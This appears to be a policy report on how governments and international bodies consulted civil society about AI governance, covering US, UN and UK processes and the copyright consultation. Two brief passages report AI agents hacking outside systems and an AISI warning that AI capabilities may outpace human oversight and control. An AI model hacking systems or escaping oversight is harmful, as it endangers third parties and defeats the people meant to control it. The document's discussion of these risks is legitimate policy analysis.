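The Senate's AI Insight Forums were the best-known example. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three other senators, from both parties, held nine of them between September and December 2023. They invited more than 150 guests in all and kept the press and public out. More than 60 senators came to the first forum, but they had to submit their questions in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to letting technology billionaires address Congress behind closed doors.

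The senators' first guest list included the heads of Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk. It also included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups. The British government invited no unions to the summit it held seven weeks after the senators' meeting.

One of the last forums, on 6 December, dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its guests included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such systems could cause human extinction, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies how technology affects people now. Many guests' written statements are public, but without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell which arguments the senators questioned or found convincing.

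In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap based on the forums. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left much of the work on regulation to Senate committees. Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of favouring industry. The senators had not shared a draft of the roadmap with guests through the forums, and did not have to explain to them how they had used the discussions.

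### The consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute

The US government's AI Safety Institute offered outside organisations a more practical role, helping to write guidance on testing AI and managing its risks. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In late 2023 NIST invited organisations to take part, and the resulting consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members.

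Most members were companies and universities, but CDT, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research also joined. The original list included the AFL-CIO's technology institute as a provisional member. Each member signed a research agreement with NIST and promised to contribute expertise, data or other resources. This favoured organisations that could lend technical staff. For example, a tenants' group might know how landlords misuse screening software but have little to offer a working group on model testing.

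The agreement also let the government change what members would work on. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement that left out earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. In it, NIST asked members to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". A group that had joined to work on discrimination now had to decide whether it could still do so within the consortium.

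In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to focus on national security risks and working with industry, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. It is unclear how much influence civil society members of the consortium have had since the American change. Under the original arrangement they could contribute to technical guidance, but they could not stop a new administration from changing the centre's purpose.

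### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration made its next arrangements for frontier AI largely in private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government would review certain powerful models before release. Officials met their internal deadline of 1 August, but only a few people had seen the framework, according to Semafor. Smaller companies and developers of open-source models were generally left out of the discussions.

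Civil society groups objected to both the secrecy and the voluntary approach. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". On 9 September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework and develop it openly, in a letter published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity, so the demand for openness did not come only from the administration's usual opponents. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it.

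On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four kinds of checks, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
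- assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports

The accord is not legally enforceable. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law later, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A non-profit that tests models might get work as an outside evaluator. But the four commitments do not require a company to publish its evaluator's findings, and they give workers, consumers and rights groups no part in the meetings on standards.

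No civil society body signed the accord, and neither the White House nor the companies appear to have consulted one on its wording. The only White House guests named in the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* were technology executives, several of whom did not sign. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say who would belong to it or how it would work.

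Aguirre and the coalition were responding to the June order and its framework, but their objections also apply to the accord. The accord's text is public, which partly meets the demand for openness, but its commitments are still voluntary. Some groups wanted governments to go further than company promises. On the day of the signing, more than 60 civil society groups and experts proposed a global moratorium.

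### How groups got into the UN's Global Dialogue

In August 2025, all UN member states agreed to set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance involving "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the meetings to two days and excludes military AI. Each year the Assembly's president picks two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to choose the main topics and write a summary.

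The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Their preparations lasted eight months and included regional and online consultations. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, anyone could send written suggestions until 30 April 2026, and the organisers received and published 1,532. Aneja and Gupta (2026) reported in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

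Groups could also comment on the co-chairs' draft note on the meeting's themes and structure, released on 1 April. Two weeks later, 32 organisations replied in a letter, published as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They liked the themes but wanted changes to the procedure. They asked for at least half the speaking time to go to participants from outside government, and for background papers to arrive seven working days ahead. They also wanted reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with contributions and where participants disagreed.

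Civil society groups that wanted to attend in Geneva on 6 and 7 July had to register online and upload a signed nomination letter for their representative. The United Nations did not admit individuals without an organisation, and the organisers reviewed every request. These rules were much more open than a minister's invitation list, but they excluded people affected by AI who did not belong to an organised group. Travel was another obstacle, though donors, including two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, paid for or otherwise supported some participants from developing countries.

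The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), in an earlier account of a talk by the co-chairs, gave 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries. On either count the meeting was far larger than the Bletchley summit. But the US stayed outside the process or on its margins, according to Aneja and Gupta, although most leading AI companies are American.

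### The discussion of safe and secure AI

The Dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. A government representative and a non-government representative led each discussion together, so people outside government could help run the sessions as well as speak in them. The co-chairs had invited both to volunteer through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

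Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, led the discussion of safe and secure AI. Finlay had chaired the session on national policy at Bletchley. Her organisation has had large AI companies among its members, so it was not wholly independent of industry.

After the dialogue, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026) proposed in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that companies release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also called for companies to publish their safety procedures and for a fund to help poorer governments and civil society groups attend future meetings. The proposals are their own and do not bind the countries that took part.

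Five civil society coalitions published a joint account, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), at the end of July. They praised the co-chairs' commitment to involving different groups but said that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and that there were few opportunities to talk directly with governments. They asked the organisers to help with visas, confirm speakers in advance, and provide another way to contribute for people who could not attend or speak.

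The coalitions asked for a "precautionary approach" to developing and deploying AI. They also proposed bans or moratoriums on specific uses and systems, including biometric mass surveillance and systems that substantially increase the threat from biological or nuclear weapons. Like the September call for a moratorium, their list covered both present harms and risks from frontier AI.

The co-chairs' official summary was more general and did not include the bans the coalitions wanted or the testing thresholds that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora proposed. The co-chairs saw agreement forming in four areas: AI's benefits need weighing against its risks; countries need help to close gaps in infrastructure and skills; governments and companies should protect human rights and especially children; and no single government or company can govern AI alone. The UN presents these points as the co-chairs' own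 observations.

The UN also announced a pledge on children's safety and a network for building AI skills, and its website for voluntary projects listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives. Aneja and Gupta doubted that discussion alone could do much about harms that researchers and civil society had already documented. They wanted a formal way for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. The UN defends the lack of negotiation by saying that every country can take part on equal terms. The lack of negotiation probably also made it easier to admit so many groups, since governments had no agreed text to protect from their influence.

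That may change at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. They must take other groups' contributions into account, but the General Assembly's resolution does not entitle those groups to join the talks. Civil society could therefore have a large part in the public meeting and a much smaller one when governments agree the wording.

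The table compares what each process offers civil society groups.

| Process | Who selects participants? | Do they see drafts? | Is their input published? | Is a reply owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, from those who sign up | Yes, three before the final text | Some groups published their own comments | No individual reply; the chairs explained some changes |
| EU advisory forum | The Commission, from applicants; five official bodies have permanent seats | Only if the Commission shares them | The forum must publish an annual report | No |
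| US Senate forums | Four senators | No | Many written statements, but no transcript | No |
| US institute's consortium | NIST, from organisations that apply | Possibly, through joint work on guidance | No general requirement | No |
| White House accord | The White House and companies; no known civil society role | None known | None known | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Organisations nominate their own representatives; the organisers approve them | Yes, for the themes and structure; no known draft of the summary | Yes, for written submissions | No |

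## How does the UK government consult civil society on AI in 2026?

In 2026 civil society groups reached the UK government on AI through several separate channels. The newest dealt with AI in public services and with trust in AI products. A group that wanted to influence policy on frontier AI usually had to give evidence to Parliament, ask for a meeting or write an open letter. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so no law obliges ministers to keep an advisory forum on AI.

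| Channel | Who takes part | Main subject | Does it cover frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Society Covenant | Voluntary organisations in general | How the state and civil society treat each other | Only as one policy among many |
| Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Members from public services, industry, academia and civil society | AI in public services | Only where a public body uses a frontier model |
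| AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | DSIT, the computing body BCS and others | Trust in AI and its responsible adoption | Not its stated purpose |
| Parliamentary inquiries | Anyone can write in; the committee picks witnesses | Whatever the committee chooses | Yes |
| Meetings with ministers | People and groups that ministers agree to see | Any | Yes |
| Work with AISI | Mostly specialists | Tests and research on advanced models | Yes |

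### AI in public services

The Civil Society Covenant applies to every area of policy. A charity that officials leave out of a discussion about AI can cite the Covenant's general commitments, but the Covenant did not create a body to advise on AI.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that builds shared online services, gives civil society a more practical role. Its Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met in early March 2026 and met again in June. The government wanted the panel to combine expertise from public services, including front-line workers, with expertise from industry, academia and civil society. The chair is Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the 2023 open letter to Rishi Sunak.

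Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, wrote that the panel might comment on individual AI projects, help GDS spread good practice across the public sector, and advise DSIT ministers on wider problems, such as how to buy AI systems with public trust and national control of technology in mind. By June the panel had begun working with the teams behind Gov Voice, an AI tool meant for reuse across government, and with programmes exploring AI tutors for school pupils.

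Panel members have already seen how hard it is to test a chatbot when a public body has no set of typical questions with correct answers. Tennison thought a private company might get away with a disclaimer. But wrong advice from a public body can harm the people who follow it and reduce their trust in public services.

The panel's work overlaps with frontier AI when public bodies use models such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Its members could tell a department that a model is too unreliable to advise benefit claimants. But the advice Tennison describes does not cover whether the developer should have released the model, or what tests the model should have passed first.

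She also acknowledged that the panel is a pilot, that it cannot certify that public bodies use AI responsibly, and that its members cannot represent everyone affected by AI in public services. She did not mention any duty on ministers to reply to its advice. The panel plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term, which will let outsiders compare its recommendations with what departments did.

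In June 2026 the government also launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, which had attended the civil society roundtable in August 2023. AI assurance means testing, auditing or certifying systems so that buyers and users can judge how far to trust them. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Better auditors would be useful for frontier models too. But a group that thinks the government should slow the adoption of AI, or stop some uses, starts at a disadvantage in a body set up to encourage adoption.

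### AISI and letters to ministers

AISI does the government's most detailed work on frontier models. Outside researchers can work with it on tests and safety research, but it does not appear to have a standing panel where unions, charities or rights groups can question its priorities. Contributors to the paper that followed the AI Fringe asked for public participation in AISI's work.

Anyone can write to a minister, but a letter obliges the government to do very little. In July 2025 Tim Davies of Connected by Data sent an open letter on behalf of 70 academics, campaigners and community members, asking the government to help all citizens think critically about AI and to meet them to plan public education together. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, replied after seven weeks and apologised for the delay. Clark (2025) agreed that public trust depends on "sustained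 engagement" and passed the request for a meeting to her officials. DSIT's ministers recorded no meeting with Connected by Data from October to December 2025. The published records cover only ministers, so officials may have held one.

### Who met ministers about AI in late 2025?

DSIT publishes a quarterly list of its ministers' meetings with outside people and organisations. The list for October to December 2025, last updated in March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), allows a rough comparison of who discussed AI with ministers.

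The count below includes every entry whose stated purpose mentions AI, whichever minister held the meeting. A roundtable counts as one meeting, however many guests it had, and repeat meetings with the same organisation count separately. Investors and entrepreneurs count as companies. Universities, individual academics and non-profit research institutes form their own group.

| Group | Entries | Share | Examples |
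|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 54 | 72% | OpenAI, Microsoft, SoftBank, Universal Music |
| Academics and research institutes | 13 | 17% | Stanford, the Canadian institute Mila, Alan Turing Institute |
| Civil society | 3 | 4% | TUC, Center for AI Safety, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Trade and business bodies | 1 | 1% | Founders Forum |
| Public bodies | 1 | 1% | Competition and Markets Authority |
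| Other or unclear | 3 | 4% | Elton John, on AI and copyright |
| Total | 75 | | |

Companies had 18 entries for every civil society entry. If academics count as civil society, as they did on the Bletchley guest list, the civil society total rises to 16, or 21%. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, held 62 of the 75 meetings. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, held seven, including the one with the TUC, which was about AI and the labour market.

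The subjects of the meetings explain some of the imbalance. Fifteen entries mention AI infrastructure, such as the chips and data centres that companies build and investors pay for, and a charity would have had little reason to attend those meetings. Only three entries mention AI safety, and none of those meetings was with a company. Narayan discussed safety with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and with academics at Stanford, and he talked to academics at Mila about the International AI Safety Report. On this evidence, he used his meetings with companies mainly to promote investment and adoption. But entries are rarely longer than a dozen words, and safety could easily have come up in his meeting with OpenAI, which was listed as "AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure".

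The counting rule also leaves out meetings that may have touched on AI. Narayan had five meetings on online safety with charities and campaign groups, where guests may have discussed chatbots or deepfakes. These included meetings with Samaritans and the End Violence Against Women Coalition, and a roundtable with the Molly Rose Foundation, the NSPCC and others. Counting all five would still give civil society eight entries to the companies' 54. The rule also leaves out some company meetings, such as Kendall's with Wayve, which makes AI for self-driving cars.

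The list does not show how much influence each meeting had. It leaves out how long anyone spoke, who asked for a meeting and was refused, and whether a minister changed a decision afterwards. Half an hour with the TUC could have mattered more than a dozen introductions to investors. The quarter may also be unusual, although company meetings were frequent earlier in the year too. In the first three months of 2025, DSIT (2025) recorded four meetings between Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic. In the same period, Kyle met Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the non-profit messaging service, and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla.

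### The human rights committee and the rights groups' letter

Parliamentary inquiries are more open than ministers' meetings. Anyone can send written evidence, committees question witnesses in public, and the government is expected to reply to the final report, normally within two months. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, ran such an inquiry into AI regulation.

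The committee heard from companies and the government in its last evidence session, on 25 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Meta and Microsoft broadly supported the government's approach and asked for more consistent rules across countries. When the committee asked who should be responsible if a chatbot harmed someone, the executives did not propose a legal framework. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that accountability should lie "where there's meaningful control". In a separate session, members pressed Narayan on who in government was ultimately responsible for AI ethics and for redress. Several regulators had already told the committee that a lack of resources held them back more than a lack of legal powers.

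The committee published its report in September. It called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, and based its approach on three principles: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, and the right to an effective remedy. These principles are closer to the complaints civil society groups made in 2023 than anything on the Bletchley agenda was. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

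Meanwhile, ministers concentrated on security. After a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Narayan warned in an October speech that a major cyber attack on Britain was likely. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government said it would look at stronger legal protections and at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

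Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She pointed out that even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and that it might apply to the victims rather than the AI companies. If an AI agent broke into a water company's network, for example, the water company might have to report the attack while the agent's developer did not. Polo's institute had spent years on the harms of AI already in use, but here it asked for firmer control of frontier developers. Narayan could fairly answer that a minister has to work out the details of a reporting duty before imposing one, which would explain the cautious wording but not the missing timetable.

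After the human rights committee received no reply by 14 November, ten people from rights groups and related organisations wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 17 November, and copied in Narayan. Open Rights Group published it on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories included the heads of Big Brother Watch, the Public Law Project and Action for Race Equality. Gina Neff, who had attended the Royal Society's workshop before the Bletchley summit, signed as head of her Cambridge research centre.

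They gave examples of harm from AI in use, including systems that had led to Black people being denied housing and welfare, and systems that public bodies used without proper scrutiny in decisions about refugees. They asked for an AI bill that would, at a minimum:

- put binding duties on everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use
- ban AI that is incompatible with human rights
- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money
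- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights
- contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights

The signatories feared that the missing reply might be a sign that the government "systematically overlooks" human rights when it makes AI policy. The delay is poor evidence for this, because the reply was only three days late when they wrote and governments often miss such deadlines. The lack of a bill is better evidence. In her letter the year before, Clark had cited Britain's support for the Council of Europe convention as a sign of leadership, but the groups were still asking the government to ratify it.

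Two of their demands are also hard to combine. The convention lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, but the groups wanted no exemption that would reduce the protection of rights. To meet both demands, a government would have to go further than the convention requires, and ministers would resist doing so for AISI's work with the security services.

### The prime minister's announcements of 30 November

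Burnham made his own announcements the day before Open Rights Group published the letter. He told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that humans must remain in control of AI. AISI had written to him on 29 November that, although it was highly uncertain, it believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development.

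According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. He also wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
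- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. The recent Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

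The Prime Minister's Office did not mention civil society in its announcement, but ministers may still have heard from people outside companies and government. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said he had picked up "lots of comment from various quarters". When Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the committee, asked about his talks with the laboratories, Burnham said that his intervention had come from those conversations, from AISI and from other leaders. He also mentioned the King's work on AI. No one seems to have published an account of a meeting with unions or rights groups before the announcement. DSIT published its records for autumn 2025 by March 2026, so its records for autumn 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027.

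The guardrails resembled proposals that several groups had already made. Byrne wrote that his committee had set out many of the same principles in a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* notes that Amodei had proposed risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators in a November essay. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", an idea Amodei had promoted since September. But the civil society guests at Bletchley had asked for independent testing in 2023, and by late 2026 it had so many supporters that it was unclear whose advice had persuaded the prime minister.

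The government responded much faster to AISI than to the human rights committee. Burnham quoted AISI's letter to MPs the day after it was dated, while the committee was still waiting for a reply to a report published in September. Some of this difference is reasonable, because AISI advises ministers from inside government and was warning of a fast-moving danger, while a formal reply to a committee needs several departments to agree. But the human rights report had come out ten weeks before the Liaison Committee hearing, and none of Burnham's four guardrails mentions discrimination, privacy or remedies for people harmed by AI.

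Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Ministers usually give this answer to campaigners who want a seat, and cabinet committees normally include only ministers. The Compact could be more open, because the government has almost a year to consult on a text before the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, compared with under five months before Bletchley. Past G20 presidencies have recognised separate groups for civil society (C20) and trade unions (L20), which send recommendations to governments. The Prime Minister's Office did not say whether Britain would involve these groups in the Compact.

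### The King's principles

The most prominent discussions of AI in Britain that autumn took place outside any government consultation. In September King Charles invited leaders of the AI industry, including Hassabis and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, to Dumfries House in Scotland and urged them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text with the participants in confidential talks. It published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and Burnham attended a reception at Buckingham Palace that day, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

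Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that people from charities worked on the text of the principles, along with people from government, universities, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. She does not name the charities. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the charities asked for or whether they changed any of the wording.

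The principles address concerns from both sides of the argument over AI risk. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reports that they call for prudence with the most advanced systems and that the published guidelines mention "potential existential risks". The principles also say that AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, that AI should create fulfilling work, and that power over it should be accountable.

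The Ditchley Foundation did not intend the principles as a system of regulation. Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it looked "beyond regulation" to questions about values. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but thought engineers still had to turn them into practice. He says in *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026) that this means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when it fails. The rights groups had asked Burnham for a regulator that could enforce such duties, but endorsing the principles did not commit the companies that worked on them to any.

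## Does consultation change AI policy?

Consultation on AI sometimes changes policy, but there are few documented cases. Governments usually collect views, publish a summary and continue with much the same plan. In the clearest exception, the UK government dropped its preferred change to copyright law after receiving more than 11,000 responses. Opponents of the change also had allies in Parliament, so it is hard to say how much the consultation achieved by itself.

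### A four-step test of influence

An outside view has influenced policy if it passes four steps:

1. Someone raised it with officials.
2. Officials recorded it.
3. The government answered it, either by accepting it or by giving reasons for refusing.
4. The government then made a decision that would otherwise have been different.

Documents can usually settle the first three. The fourth depends on what ministers would have done if nobody had raised the view, and no record can show that directly. Ministers may have already planned the decision, or companies and foreign governments may have asked for the same thing in the same month. Both government and charities also have reasons to exaggerate the effect of consultation, since a government wants to appear to have listened and a charity wants to show its funders a success.

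Consultation can also change policy without leaving evidence. If a union official privately warns a minister that a proposal will cause a strike, the minister may drop it before anyone else hears of it. A lack of evidence for the fourth step therefore does not prove that a consultation failed.

The best available evidence comes from comparing a government's draft policy with the version it publishes after hearing objections. A reversal is stronger evidence that consultation had an effect when ministers had publicly committed to the original plan, because changing it was politically harder.

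### Two views from the pre-Summit events

In its summary of the 2023 pre-Summit engagement, the UK government recorded two views that it then appeared to act on. One was that people needed a clearer, evidence-based picture of AI's risks. The government called this a key theme and suggested a synthesis of the research. Two days later, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support one, which became the International AI Safety Report.

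But ministers had already planned the report when officials published the summary. Rishi Sunak had announced it five days earlier, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). All four partner events had taken place by then, but the Royal Society workshop was only the day before his speech, which probably left too little time for it to prompt an international proposal. The earlier events could have prompted one, but on 4 September, before any of the partner events, the government had already made a shared understanding of frontier risks one of its objectives for the summit. The government came closest to crediting participants in the chair's summary, where it wrote that people had identified a "fragmented and incomplete understanding" of frontier AI before the summit as well as during it. The request for better evidence therefore passes the first three steps, but there is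 no good evidence for the fourth.

The other view was that AI could create or perpetuate bias and so lead to discrimination. The UK government responded by promising that the new AI Safety Institute would explore risks "raised across our stakeholder discussions", and gave bias as an example. This ties a promise to a comment more closely than anything in the case of the report. But officials already knew about bias before the events, because fairness was one of the five principles in the White Paper of March 2023.

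The promise lasted about 15 months, until ministers renamed AISI and ruled out a focus on bias. A different party was in power by then, and the roundtable summary did not bind it. The people who had raised the issue had no way to hold the government to its answer.

### Public consultations in the US, Colombia and Australia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence from outside the UK, comparing formal calls for comment in three countries. In the US, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models that anyone can download and adapt. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI, and Australia's industry department asked about a discussion paper on responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because all three published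 the comments they received.

The researchers listed everyone who had responded and grouped them by how they described themselves. They then asked how and when each government contacted the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a cross-section of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

| | US | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
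| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) | 161 (36%) |
| Companies and business bodies | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) | 136 (30%) |
| Universities and research groups | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) | 66 (15%) |
| Charities and other civil society groups | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) | 65 (15%) |
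| Time from deadline to government's report | About four months | Six days | Five and a half months |

The shares for Australia are of the 447 public responses. The rows leave out public bodies and a few responses that fit no group.

Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population replied. That is a harsh standard, since 1% of Australians would be over 250,000 people, far more than a department could expect to hear from in detail. The mix of respondents matters more. Academics sent more than half of the Colombian responses. Individuals sent most of the American responses, but Aaronson and Moreno thought these individuals were mainly insiders with a stake in the argument over open models.

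The governments made it difficult for others to respond. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It announced the consultation in speeches in Washington and in the Federal Register. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline.

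Australia consulted much more extensively, allowing two months and holding 11 roundtables, three of them with ministers, as well as an online town hall for 345 people. The department did not name the participants, so Aaronson and Moreno could not check who attended. The consultation overlapped with the release of an official report on Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment on AI.

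The three governments also responded to comments differently. On 21 March 2024, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had "listened to concerns", although the public still had six days to comment. Aaronson and Moreno found that NTIA's July report did not show how comments had influenced it.

Colombia's ministry said that comments had improved its roadmap, and told the researchers by email that its staff had analysed them carefully. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. Staff could have read the 73 responses in six days, so the ministry's account may be true, but outsiders would struggle to check it.

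The Australian government described what it had heard and linked people's concerns to particular measures. It set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024, to design safeguards for AI, and said it would consider a permanent one.

Aaronson and Moreno graded the governments on a scale adapted from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body. Like Arnstein's ladder, the scale rises from informing people to letting them decide. They concluded that all three governments had informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but none had been "responsive".

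That grade fits the US and Colombia better than Australia. Aaronson and Moreno say that the Australian government set up its expert group in response to comments, and they do not explain how large a change would count as responsive. Australia passes the first three steps of the test and may pass the fourth, although an advisory group is an easy concession and ministers might have created one anyway. The study gives strong evidence that the American and Colombian governments left the public unable to see what happened to its comments, but weaker evidence that the comments had no effect, because the researchers relied mainly on published documents.

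### The UK White Paper consultation

The UK government gave a much fuller reply to its consultation on the AI Regulation White Paper, but it kept the main part of its plan. The consultation ran for 12 weeks and closed on 21 June 2023. The government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) reports 409 written responses, or 359 without duplicates and blanks. Officials also spoke to 364 people, mostly at roundtables. One roundtable concerned AI's effects on marginalised communities, and Viscount Camrose chaired another with members of the public.

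Charities and campaign groups sent 28 of the 359 responses. The government grouped unions with companies and trade associations and reported one total of 132 for all three, so readers cannot tell how many responses came from unions.

The UK government's White Paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, without a new law. Most people who answered the question wanted regulators to have a legal duty to take the principles into account. The government said it expected to introduce the duty eventually, but first wanted to see how the principles worked without it. Most respondents also thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress, and some suggested an AI ombudsman. The government replied that it was still studying who should be liable. It refused a request to add human rights to the principles, because existing law already required regulators to respect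 those rights.

The government changed other parts of its plan. It set up a central team to monitor AI risks and said this reflected respondents' recommendations. It also dropped its idea of a shared pool of AI experts for regulators, although most respondents had supported it. Regulators had explained that they needed skills suited to their own fields, so the government offered them money to build those skills instead. A few regulators with practical knowledge therefore had more influence than most respondents, which was reasonable because the regulators would have to do the work.

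On frontier AI, the government said repeated calls for specific rules had led it to explore binding requirements for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The consultation appears to have had some influence, though the Bletchley summit, which the government hosted after the consultation closed, could also have changed its thinking. The government promised only to publish an update by the end of 2024. Rights groups were still asking for an AI bill in late 2026.

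UK government officials said in *AI regulation* (2023) that the responses had "informed and strengthened" the framework. But in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) saw "very little movement" from the original proposals, and Computer Weekly also reported that the government had stuck to its approach. The responses did influence the expert pool and the risk team, but the government kept to its larger decision not to legislate. It took more than seven months to reply, although its guidance recommends 12 weeks.

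### Why did the copyright consultation end differently?

In December 2024 the UK government consulted on how copyright law should apply when companies train AI on books, music and other creative work. It set out four options and said which one it preferred. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of people who responded through the online survey, which accounted for almost nine-tenths of the responses.

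| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless the copyright owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The remaining 1.5% gave no preference. About 80 officials read the responses, because the government had promised that people would analyse them without AI.

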